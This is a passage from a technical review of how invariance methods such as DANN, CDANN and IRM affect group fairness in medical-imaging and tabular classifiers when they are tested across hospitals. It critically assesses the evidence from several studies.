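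Most of the domains are also artificial. A developer is unlikely to train a classifier on people with straight hair and then deploy it only on people with bangs. The X-ray experiments use images from a single hospital, so they include none of the differences in equipment, referral and record-keeping between hospitals. Lin and colleagues argue that dividing a single dataset into domains often fails to produce meaningful shifts in the images or strong correlations between group and label. The four image styles they use as domains differ more, but deployed systems rarely face a change from photos to sketches either.

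The statistical evidence is limited too. The X-ray tables give one area under the curve per method without a measure of uncertainty, and the CelebA, AffectNet and Jigsaw figures come from three runs. DomainBed's main lesson was that carefully tuning the baselines can erase a new method's lead. The FATDM paper mentions tuning γ for FATDM but describes no comparable search for DANN, CDANN, CORAL or IRM, whose results can depend strongly on their penalty weights.

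In each of the three studies, the researchers' own method performed best. Even the *Face4FairShifts* benchmark isn't fully independent, because it shares authors with the paper that introduced FEDORA, the method with the smallest gap in the benchmark's comparison of age classifiers across genders.

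## Experiments that remove group information

The penalties that remove domain information can be used to remove group information instead. If DANN's discriminator is trained to predict a patient's sex from Z, rather than the hospital, the reversed gradient pushes g to remove information about sex from the representation. Researchers call this fair representation learning. It requires data from only one hospital, so it is easier to test than domain generalization, but this also limits what the tests can show about a new hospital.

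### Putting the group in place of the domain

*Exchanging Lessons Between Algorithmic Fairness and Domain Generalization* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) points out that methods in the two fields often match the same statistic, across groups in fairness and across domains in domain generalization. Replacing the domain D with the group A turns each condition into a known fairness criterion.

| Method | Condition with A in place of D | Fairness criterion |
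|---|---|---|
| DANN | Z ⊥ A | Demographic parity |
| CDANN | Z ⊥ A given Y | Equalized odds |
| IRM | Y ⊥ A given Z | A score means the same risk in every group |

The first two rows follow because predictions depend only on Z. If Z has the same distribution for men and women, so do the predictions. If this holds separately among sick and healthy patients, both sexes have the same true and false positive rates.

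The third row is the earlier suggestion by Arjovsky and colleagues to treat groups as domains. When Z is a single number, the classifier's score, researchers call this criterion group sufficiency. Creager and colleagues observe that the IRMv1 penalty pushes a neural network toward group sufficiency when the groups serve as environments. A zero penalty doesn't prove that the criterion holds.

When a disease is more common in one group, an informative but imperfect score can't exactly satisfy any two of the three criteria. A developer who removes group information therefore has to choose which kind of invariance to enforce.

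Each of the three conditions concerns a single domain. In the earlier example, all three hold at hospital F, but the same classifier has a 40-point gap at hospital B. The earlier result on stable error rates therefore combined label-conditional group invariance with CDANN's original condition, which applies across domains.

### Seven tasks with altered prevalence

Parikh and colleagues tested overall and label-conditional group invariance on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks:

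- **Adult:** predict from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000, with sex as the sensitive attribute.
- **Dutch:** predict from Dutch census records whether a person has a high-level occupation, with sex as the attribute.
- **Communities & Crime:** predict whether a community has above-median violent crime. The groups are communities with a lower or higher share of Black residents.
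- **Taiwan credit:** predict whether a borrower will default, with sex as the attribute.
- **COMPAS:** predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend within two years, with race as the attribute.
- **Edema and cardiomegaly:** detect these conditions on X-rays from CheXpert, with sex as the attribute.

To widen the difference in prevalence, they removed half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer. In the Dutch dataset, this left 20% of women and 62% of men with a positive label in the training data. They altered the test data in the same way. To enforce invariance, they used Fair Normalizing Flows, which models the probability density of each group's representation and trains the densities to match.

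Each cell in the table lists results for ERM, overall invariance and label-conditional invariance, in that order. Gaps are in percentage points. The main text doesn't specify how the two rate differences are combined into an equalized-odds gap.

| Task | Demographic parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 40 / 4 / 17 | 28 / 40 / 8 | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 |
| Dutch | 30 / 1 / 27 | 5 / 31 / 3 | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 |
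| Communities & Crime | 43 / 5 / 40 | 20 / 28 / 28 | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 |
| Taiwan credit | 7 / 1 / 4 | 8 / 14 / 1 | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 |
| COMPAS | 21 / 2 / 10 | 15 / 11 / 4 | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 |
| Edema | 15 / 1 / 5 | 10 / 5 / 2 | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 |
| Cardiomegaly | 13 / 1 / 4 | 9 / 5 / 1 | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 |

Overall invariance nearly eliminated the demographic parity gap on every task, but it increased the equalized-odds gap on four of the five tabular datasets. The largest increase was on Dutch, from 5 points to 31, while AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.71. To give women and men the same distribution of Z when three times as many men are positive, the network has to give some negative women representations similar to those of positive men, or the reverse. On the Taiwan data, removing information about sex overall made sex easier to detect among people with the same label.

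Label-conditional invariance reduced the equalized-odds gap on every task except Communities & Crime, and lowered AUROC by at most 0.03. Communities & Crime has only 400 test examples, and its gap varied widely between training runs.

The size of this benefit is uncertain because an appendix table listing the same experiment run by run has much worse figures for label-conditional invariance. In that table, the method's equalized-odds gaps are 6 to 7 points on Dutch, slightly above ERM's, and 41 to 48 points on Adult, where the main table has 8. Other appendix tables agree with the main one, so the run-by-run figures may come from different settings.

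The equalized-odds gap also depends on the classification threshold. With the threshold chosen on validation data, as in the main results, overall invariance has a gap of 40 points on Adult. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the gap is 6 points, because the classifier then makes few positive predictions for either sex.

### Why overall invariance helped on the X-rays

On COMPAS and both X-ray tasks, overall invariance lowered the equalized-odds gap. The edema results suggest why. In the test data, 30.9% of men and 20.5% of women have edema, so a classifier with equal error rates should still flag men more often. The label-conditional version has nearly equal error rates and flags men about 5 points more often than women. The difference is 15 points under ERM, about 10 more than that, and 1 point under overall invariance, about 4 less. These deviations are close to the measured equalized-odds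 gaps of 10 for ERM and 5 for overall invariance.

On this account, overall invariance helps when ERM exaggerates the difference between groups by more than full invariance suppresses it. On Dutch, ERM's 30-point difference was already close to the label-conditional version's 27 points, so removing the difference did great harm. The account doesn't explain the Adult result, probably because only about 6% of women in that dataset are positive, so a large gap in true positive rates barely changes how often the classifier labels women positive overall.

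It also predicts that a moderate penalty should work better than a strong one. At about half the maximum penalty weight, overall invariance reduced the equalized-odds gap to 1.9 points for edema and 1.0 for cardiomegaly, with almost no loss of AUROC. Both gaps were smaller than with label-conditional invariance at the same weight. The condition that is better in theory is therefore not always the better penalty when training only partly enforces it.

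### Harm to calibration, and hidden differences in severity

Overall invariance forces the average predicted risk to be the same in both groups. If edema is 10.4 percentage points more common in men than in women, the average prediction must be wrong for at least one sex, and the two average errors must differ by 10.4 points. The network overestimated women's risk by 6.9 points and underestimated men's by 3.2, a difference of 10.1 points. The difference was 1.3 points with ERM and still 7.2 with label-conditional invariance. The ranking of patients hardly changed, but a doctor who reads the score as a probability would be misled about both sexes.

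Label-conditional invariance can also hide differences in severity. Suppose doctors tend to diagnose women later, so sick women have more advanced disease than sick men. To make Z identical for the two groups, the network would have to represent an advanced case in a woman like a milder case in a man.

A weaker penalty, which matches only the groups' average scores within each label, can still leave the groups with different error rates. On the Dutch dataset, Parikh and colleagues reduced the differences in average score to zero, but the equalized-odds gap in thresholded decisions was 8.1 points, compared with 5.5 for ERM.

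### The prevalence-shift test

One tabular experiment did change the data between training and testing. Parikh and colleagues trained on data in which both groups had the same prevalence, then removed more and more positive examples from one group in the test data. With overall invariance, the demographic parity gap grew from 2 points to 19. With label-conditional invariance, it grew from 1 point to 32, but the equalized-odds gap stayed small, going from 5 points to 3.

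As shown earlier, any fixed classifier, including one trained by ERM, keeps its error rates under this kind of shift, so the stable equalized-odds gap is not evidence that invariance helps. Label-conditional invariance makes the gap small to begin with, much as a fairness penalty does. The X-ray tasks had the altered prevalence in both training and test data, and the paper notes that they do not test a new deployment shift.

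### No method removed the group completely

To check how much group information remained, Parikh and colleagues trained several new classifiers, called probes, to predict the group from Z. An AUROC of 0.50 is chance. On the tabular data, the best probe's AUROC was 0.52 to 0.58 after overall invariance. On the X-rays, the best probe's AUROC for sex fell from 0.98 under ERM to between 0.60 and 0.64 with the strongest penalties. These scores are still above chance, so all the results above concern approximate invariance.

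DANN and CDANN did much worse at removing information about sex when sex replaced the hospital as the domain. Across eight penalty strengths and five training runs, probes could still recover sex from the X-ray representations, with an AUROC of about 0.95 in the reported results. Yet the equalized-odds gaps on edema were only 3.3 points for DANN and 7.4 for CDANN, so a small fairness gap does not prove that group information is absent from the representation. If both methods had achieved their aims, CDANN should have had the smaller gap.

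The same weakness could affect experiments that hide the domain. In their comparisons, Pham et al. and Lian et al. report DANN's accuracy and fairness, but if its representations still revealed the domain, poor results would be evidence more against the training method than against marginal invariance.

A separate search covered 51 configurations on edema, with one training run each. Some methods left linear probes near chance, but more flexible probes still predicted the group with an AUROC above 0.8. The most thorough erasure method brought every probe close to chance, but it lowered the AUROC for edema from 0.84 to about 0.75. Probes would also score at chance on a network that always gives the same output. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits from hiding the group because their methods hid it only partly, and the penalty just discouraged the network from relying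 on it too much.

### A proof for unchanged data

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, ask when hiding the group can improve accuracy for each group. They divide an image into disease features and group features, such as the lesion and the surrounding skin color in a photo of a skin lesion. They call data unbiased if the group features add nothing to the prediction once the disease features are known. Their proof has three steps:

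1. Hiding the group is *effective* only if ERM would have used group features. With enough data, ERM uses them only if they help to predict the label, so the training data must be biased.
2. Hiding the group is *harmless* only if the new representation keeps everything useful for predicting the label in the test data. Since it excludes group features, the test data must be unbiased.
3. If the training and test data have the same distribution, they can't be biased and unbiased at once. The method therefore can't be both effective and harmless.

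The second step assumes that a representation independent of the group uses no group features. This isn't always true, because a network can use group features to cancel a difference between groups, as in the earlier example where g flips some readings from the better scanner. But the practical conclusion doesn't depend on this step. With unlimited data and a flexible network, ERM reaches the lowest possible average loss on the training distribution, so a constraint can't lower it. With little data, a constraint may help by preventing overfitting, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge.

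The proof concerns accuracy, so it doesn't rule out a smaller equalized-odds gap on unchanged data, such as the one in the label-conditional results above. The proof does imply that narrowing the gap won't improve accuracy and will often lower it.

### Three kinds of bias in the training data

Hiding the group could still help if the training data are biased and the target data are not. To test this, Jones and colleagues used five collections of chest X-rays, skin photos and eye scans. With the different sensitive attributes, these gave 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. They treated the original data as unbiased and altered half of the positive cases in one group in three ways:

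- **Presentation:** they blurred the images, so the disease looked different in that group.
- **Prevalence:** they deleted the cases, so the disease seemed rarer.
- **Annotation:** they relabeled the cases as healthy, to imitate missed diagnoses.

They then used 660 training runs to compare ERM with an adversarial method that hides the group and with a label-conditional version of that method. When the training and test data were both unaltered, hiding the group left accuracy about the same or lowered it in every combination, as the proof predicts.

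When the training data were biased and the test data were unaltered, hiding the group raised accuracy for the disadvantaged group only with presentation bias, and only where a network could easily recognize the group from the image. It provided little benefit with the other two biases. Where the group was hard to recognize, hiding it substantially lowered accuracy for both groups, perhaps because the few features that reveal the group also help to identify the disease. The label-conditional version followed the same pattern.

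The source and target differ in these experiments, but the researchers report accuracy for each group, which isn't enough to calculate the equalized-odds gap. They also chose the penalty weight by checking that the adversary did no better than always guessing the larger group. Given what independent probes found in DANN's representations, the networks may have kept much of the group information that training was meant to remove.

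Jones and colleagues explain that more realistic tests are hard to run because they would require biased training data and unbiased test data. Researchers rarely know all the biases in a dataset, and anyone who had an unbiased dataset could simply train on it.

### When the link between group and label reverses

Creager and colleagues describe a case where using group features would clearly fail over time. A hospital serves two populations, and at first COVID-19 is common in one and rare in the other. A classifier can do well by recognizing which population a patient belongs to, but it may do worse than chance if the outbreak moves to the other population.

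"Environment Inference for Invariant Learning" altered the Adult data so that 94% of men and 6% of women had high incomes in training, and reversed these figures in the test data. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92.7% in training to 31.1% on the test data. The paper's own method, EIIL, which is related to IRM, reached 78.8% on the test data without seeing anyone's group. It also made the meaning of a given score more similar across groups. The researchers chose each method's settings using test results, so all the accuracies are optimistic.

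In the experiments on internet comments mentioned earlier, Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020, *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*) ran a similar test that measured equalized odds. The groups were comments that did or didn't mention a certain identity. They built two training domains in which mentioning the identity agreed with the toxic label 80% and 90% of the time, and a test domain in which it agreed only 10% of the time. IRM used the domains in its usual way, with no group labels, so this tests the original method, not group invariance.

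For comments about Black people, IRM reduced the averaged equalized-odds gap in the test domain from 49.6 points to 29.8 and raised accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1%. For comments about Muslims, the gap fell from 48.8 points to 32.5. Accuracy in the training domains dropped by 4 to 5 points. The improvement in fairness is large compared with the variation between the ten runs, but a classifier with a gap of 30 points is still very unfair. Accuracy also remained far below the roughly 80% that the researchers estimated for a classifier that ignores identity.

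IRM also relied partly on comment length, which had a stable relation to toxicity in these data but doesn't make a comment toxic. Adragna and colleagues suggest that separate forums, with different topics and attitudes, could serve as natural domains.

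## Tests across real hospitals and populations

Rotating X-rays changes only the orientation of the images, whereas moving to a new hospital changes the scanners, patients, referral habits and labeling practices all at once. According to the systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, models lost up to 24% of their specificity at outside sites, which means more false positives. If most of those errors fall on one group, they create a fairness gap.

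Yang and colleagues, whose network trained on Stanford data showed a new sex gap on Boston data, also trained thousands of other networks to study how fairness transfers between real datasets. They used DANN and CDANN, but not to align representations across hospitals.

### Six X-ray collections, one source hospital

The study covers six public collections of chest X-rays. The last three columns are percentages of images.

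| Collection | Location | Images | Race recorded | Aged 18–40 | Aged 80–100 | No finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | Yes | 13.8 | 15.1 | 39.8 |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | Yes | 13.9 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | No | 27.7 | 0.9 | 53.8 |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | No | 27.3 | 0.9 | no label |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | No | 9.2 | 22.6 | 34.9 |
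| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | No | 16.0 | 5.1 | 41.2 |

In the main experiments, the researchers trained networks on the Boston images alone. They covered four tasks (no finding, cardiomegaly, pneumothorax, and effusion, which is fluid around the lungs) and four sensitive attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race). For each pairing of task and attribute, they tried six training methods (ERM, DANN, CDANN, resampling, GroupDRO and a moving average of the network's weights) with 12 hyperparameter settings and three random seeds each, for a total of 4 × 4 × 6 × 12 × 3 = 3,456 networks.

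They also trained networks on 32,259 skin images and 6,800 eye images. The gaps on skin images were small, but the rate of missed eye disease differed by 43 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 60–80. The tests on outside data cover only X-rays.

In this study, the discriminators of DANN and CDANN predict the patient's group, so the networks are trained to be invariant to group rather than hospital. A discriminator couldn't learn to distinguish hospitals because the study has only one source hospital. The results therefore can't show whether matching hospitals preserves fairness. The study doesn't include CORAL or IRM.

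The fairness gap is the difference between groups in the more harmful error rate, which is the false positive rate for "no finding" and the false negative rate for the three diseases. With ERM, the gaps between age groups in Boston reached 30 points. For cardiomegaly, the oldest and youngest adults differed by about 20 points, and some DANN and GroupDRO networks closed this gap while keeping a similar AUROC.

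Yang and colleagues measured how much group information a network had kept by freezing its representation and training a logistic regression on it to predict the group. Networks that had kept more of this information also had larger gaps in Boston. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was predicting "no finding", and 0.59 for sex when the task was predicting pneumothorax.

### Source fairness was a poor guide to target fairness

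For every combination of task and attribute, networks with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere, but fairness carried over only sometimes. Among the 16 combinations, the correlation between a network's fairness gap in Boston and its gap on outside data was negative in five and weakly positive (below 0.5) in three. It was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race. In the second case, a developer who picked the fairest network in Boston would tend to get one of the less fair networks elsewhere.

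These correlations show whether the networks keep their ranking at the new hospital, which is what matters for choosing between them. A developer who wants a small gap also needs to know its size there, because the correlation would be a perfect 1 even if every network's gap doubled.

### How a difference between hospitals can look like a gap between groups

Yang and colleagues merged the five outside collections into one test set, except where they state otherwise. Merging can create a gap that exists in none of the collections, as in the example of the two banks. Based on the table, the NIH collection supplies about 40% of the merged images of patients aged 18–40 but only about 1% of those aged 80 or over. If a network makes more errors on the NIH images than on the others, the merged data will show an age gap even if the network has the same error rate for all ages within each collection.

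Race doesn't have this problem in their study, because Stanford is the only outside collection that records it. But Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) show in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* how large the effect can be when a test set combines Boston and Stanford. They trained 117 X-ray classifiers, one for each combination of 13 findings and nine public image encoders, and used one threshold per classifier for all groups and hospitals. The table shows how many classifiers had a statistically significant difference between races, and the median difference in false positive rates between the best and worst group.

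| Test patients | Significant AUROC difference | Significant false positive difference | Median false positive difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals | 40 of 117 | 117 of 117 | 21 points |
| Boston only | 0 of 117 | 107 of 117 | 12 points |
| Stanford only | 0 of 117 | 54 of 117 | 6 points |

All 552 Hispanic patients in the test data came from Boston, while 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from Stanford, so comparing these two groups in the combined data largely compares the two hospitals. One pneumothorax classifier gave false alarms for 34% of the images of Asian patients without the condition and 11% of the images of Hispanic patients without it.

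The zeros in the table don't prove that the classifiers rank patients of every race equally well, because in Boston an AUROC difference typically had to exceed about 8 points to stand out from chance, even before the correction for testing many models. The false positive differences are clearer. The group with the fewest false positives also tended to have the fewest correct detections, as happens when a classifier gives one group lower scores overall. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore suggest examining each group's threshold before retraining.

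The classifiers were trained on images from all the hospitals, so neither Boston nor Stanford was an unseen domain. Even so, the median gap in Boston was twice the one in Stanford. Some of that difference may come from differences in group size, since chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points in Boston and 3 in Stanford.

### Networks with less demographic information

If the source gap is a poor guide, a developer needs another way to choose a network. Yang and colleagues compared eight selection rules using only Boston data. They first discarded networks whose AUROC fell more than 5% below that of the best ERM network. For each rule, they then compared the chosen network's gap on outside data with that of the "oracle" network, the fairest one on that data, and measured how much larger it was.

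This test kept the five outside collections separate, which gave 42 settings. Stanford accounts for 16 of them (four tasks for each of four attributes). NIH, PadChest and VinDr account for eight each and SIIM for two, all for age or sex. Every result on race therefore depends on one target hospital, Stanford.

On average, choosing the network that revealed the least about the group gave a smaller gap outside Boston than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. The researchers also compared the networks with the smallest Boston gap from each training method, and DANN's had the smallest average gap outside Boston.

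The evidence for both results is weaker than the published P values suggest. The P value for DANN against ERM is 1.86 × 10⁻¹¹⁷. A rank test on two sets of 42 values can't produce a P value below 10⁻²⁵, so the test apparently compared bootstrap averages, each calculated from a random resample of the 42 settings. More resamples would make the P value smaller without adding any data. If there were 1,000 resamples for each method, the published P value implies that a random DANN average was below a random ERM average about 80% of the time. For the selection rule, the equivalent figure is about 76% with group information measured by prediction accuracy, and 59% with it measured by AUROC. These figures show a tendency rather than a near certainty, though pairing the methods within each setting might give stronger evidence.

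### Do these results conflict with the experiments on group invariance?

Parikh and colleagues found that removing group information can create new bias, and Jones and colleagues found that doing so rarely improves accuracy. Yang and colleagues' results seem to support removing it. Most of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what each study removed and measured.

The first difference is how much group information the networks lost. The harm that Parikh and colleagues describe comes from forcing the groups to have nearly identical representations. Yang and colleagues discarded networks with a low AUROC, which would exclude many in which the penalty had also destroyed information about the disease. Their logistic regression also detects only linearly encoded group information. Parikh and colleagues found that more flexible probes could still recover sex from DANN's representations,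 so the DANN networks that did well at new hospitals may have kept much of their group information.

*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) supports this explanation with a direct intervention. It applied LEACE, which erases information that a linear model can recover, to the features of X-ray networks at Stanford. Gaps between age groups shrank, although in one network a non-linear probe could still recover sex with an AUROC of 0.994. Partial removal can therefore reduce a gap even when most of the information remains.

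A correlation between group information and unfairness also has several possible causes. A network that uses age as a shortcut will encode age and have an age gap. But a setting that makes a network rely less on every weak clue could reduce both the age information and the age gap without one causing the other. The comparison of DANN with ERM is closer to an experiment because the researchers chose the training method. However, they selected the final networks by their source gap, so the comparison combines the effects of the penalty and the selection.

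The third difference is the fairness measure. Yang and colleagues' main results concern one error rate, while Parikh and colleagues examined both error rates, demographic parity and calibration. For X-rays, the two studies largely agree on the measures they both report. In Parikh and colleagues' experiments, overall invariance also narrowed the equalized-odds gap on both X-ray tasks, and the gap grew substantially only on tabular data. In both studies, smaller error-rate gaps came with larger calibration gaps. For "no finding" in Boston, the correlation between a network's error-rate gap and its calibration gap was −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. In Parikh and colleagues' cardiomegaly task, overall invariance widened the gap between the sexes in how often a positive prediction was correct, from 9 points to 17.

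Jones and colleagues' result concerns accuracy, so it is compatible with both. It is still unclear whether removing group information thoroughly helps or harms at a new hospital, because Parikh and colleagues removed more information but tested their X-ray networks only at Stanford, while Yang and colleagues tested elsewhere but probably removed less. For a developer, the two studies support using a moderate penalty and checking calibration rather than trying to erase group information completely.

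### Testing which parts of the distribution changed

When a gap grows at a new site, the right remedy depends on what changed. Schrouff and colleagues designed a test for this and applied it to the skin-disease model whose age gap widened between the United States and Colombia. The test has three steps:

1. Draw a graph of what causes what. Here age and sex affect which skin condition a patient has, and all three affect the photos.
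2. For each variable, weight the patients so that its direct causes have the same distribution at both sites.
3. Check whether the variable's average still differs between the sites, repeating the comparison on random resamples.

The weighting matters because one change can produce others. If Colombian patients are older, they will have more age-related conditions even if each condition is equally common at any given age. After weighting by age and sex, any remaining difference in the conditions must have another source.

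All three parts had changed. The median age was 40 in the American data and 44 in the Colombian data. After weighting for age and sex, three of the 27 condition categories still differed in frequency. The photos differed even among patients with the same condition, age and sex. Schrouff and colleagues tested this by comparing the outputs of a network trained on the American data, since comparing millions of pixels directly is impractical. The change in the photos is the important one for equalized odds because it means that P(X|Y,A) differs between the sites, and a representation would have to remove that difference.

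Several parts of the data can change at once when they share an unrecorded cause. A cheaper camera, for example, produces different photos and also reaches patients who could not afford the old one and may be sicker. The intensive care data, all from one Boston hospital, show a similar pattern. Men made up 50% of the 17,641 patients in the general units and 65% of the 10,442 in the cardiac units, and other illnesses and treatments also differed after weighting. The likely common cause is the reason for admission, which was not available to the model.

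This experiment also shows that correcting fairness using source data alone can make a model less fair in a new setting. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the model's predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units, the source domain. The largest accuracy gap there fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, it rose from about 7 points to 11.4, and the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16.

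The test is a limited guide to what is invariant. A developer can't run it without labeled data from the target hospital. A wrong graph would lead to the wrong weights. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a difference in a small sample doesn't prove that there is none.

### The same patients on two kinds of camera

In *FairDomain*, Tian, Wen and colleagues (2024) removed most of these changes by imaging the same patients in two ways. The source images came from a three-dimensional scan of the retina and the target images from a laser camera. The task was to detect glaucoma in 10,000 patients at one eye hospital, with 2,000 reserved for testing. Since the patients are the same, a change in the gap must come from the images or from how the network processes them.

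The study is one of the few to report IRM's effect on group differences in medical images. It also includes G2DM, a domain generalization method that matches distributions, and CDTrans, an adaptation method that uses unlabeled target images. The gaps below are differences in AUROC points between the best and worst groups.

| Method and test images | Overall AUROC | Sex gap | Race gap | Ethnicity gap |
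|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation, source | 0.803 | 1.0 | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| No adaptation, target | 0.537 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| IRM, target | 0.672 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 11.9 |
| G2DM, target | 0.616 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| CDTrans, target | 0.633 | 0.3 | 4.4 | 5.6 |

Without adaptation, all three gaps in this table shrank after the change of camera because the network was barely better than chance for everyone. Tian and colleagues write that group disparities generally get worse after the change, which is true for outlining the optic cup, a part of the optic nerve, but not for the results in this table.

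IRM had the best overall AUROC and nearly eliminated the race gap, but the gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients tripled. That increase may be partly chance. Only 4% of the patients are Hispanic, or about 80 in a test set of this size, so the AUROC for that group has a standard error of roughly 6 points. IRM normally compares at least two source domains, but here all the source images are of one kind, so its result depends on how the researchers divided them. G2DM had small gaps on all three attributes but a lower AUROC. None of these figures measures equalized odds.

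### A broad benchmark with few outside tests

Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, compared 11 training methods on ten medical datasets, training more than 7,000 networks in total. Their out-of-distribution tests used two pairs of datasets: the Stanford and Boston X-rays, and brain scans from MRI scanners of two different strengths. They chose each network using source data, then tested it on the other dataset in the pair.

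No method was significantly better than ERM in overall AUROC, the AUROC of the worst-served group or the AUROC gap between groups. Some methods ranked above ERM on the source but below it on the target. SWAD, which averages a network's weights during training and ignores groups, ranked first for overall and worst-group AUROC. The benchmark doesn't include DANN, CDANN, CORAL or IRM, and its three adversarial methods hide group membership, as in Yang and colleagues' study.

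The lack of a significant winner is only weak evidence against small or moderate benefits. The X-rays have three sensitive attributes and the brain scans two, so testing each pair of datasets in both directions gives ten comparisons. With 11 methods and ten comparisons, the significance test that Zong and colleagues used requires two methods' average ranks to differ by about 4.8. A method could beat ERM fairly consistently without the difference being significant.

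More recent studies test their own methods across hospitals but have similar measurement problems. *CIPHER*, whose reductions in AUROC gaps are described above, trained on 14,138 images from Stanford and tested on 8,347 from Boston. It measures each gap as the difference between the best and worst group, which is above zero by chance even if all groups are equal. Lotfinia and colleagues estimate that chance alone produces a typical race gap of 4.6 AUROC points in a Boston test set five times as large as *CIPHER*'s, so some of the reported reductions could be noise. *FairGen* (2026), which trains classifiers on synthetic images, did better on some fairness measures than on others in three outside cohorts.

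### What real hospitals leave confounded

Tests on real sites have shown effects that tests on artificially rotated X-rays could not. Fairness rankings can reverse between collections, and a correction at one site can do harm at another. Patients, diseases and images can also all change together, so a researcher often can't tell which change was responsible. When the Stanford network began to misclassify sick women in Boston, the cause could have been the scanners, the women's ages, how advanced their diseases were, or the labels.

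Label errors are an easily overlooked cause of differences in measured miss rates between hospitals. Suppose a network misses 10% of truly sick women at every hospital. At one hospital, 10% of the women recorded as sick are in fact healthy, and the network correctly classifies them all as healthy. Its measured miss rate there is 0.9 × 10% + 10% = 19%, although it still misses only 10% of the truly sick women. An invariance penalty that uses these labels would train the network to remove a difference caused only by errors in the records.

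Researchers can remove confounders by balancing the data. *FairFedMed* (2025) drew 10,000 X-rays each from Stanford and Boston with matching disease prevalence, so prevalence can't explain a difference between the sites. Yang and colleagues balanced age, race and disease prevalence together in a test set. Some gaps shrank, but significant ones remained. Balancing also makes the test data less representative of the hospital that will use the classifier.

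None of these studies trains DANN, CDANN, CORAL or IRM on several hospitals, with the hospital as the domain, and then measures equalized odds at a hospital left out of training. The six X-ray collections would allow this for sex and age but not for race, which only the Boston and Stanford collections record. A developer who used both to match P(Z|Y,A) would have no third hospital to test the result on.
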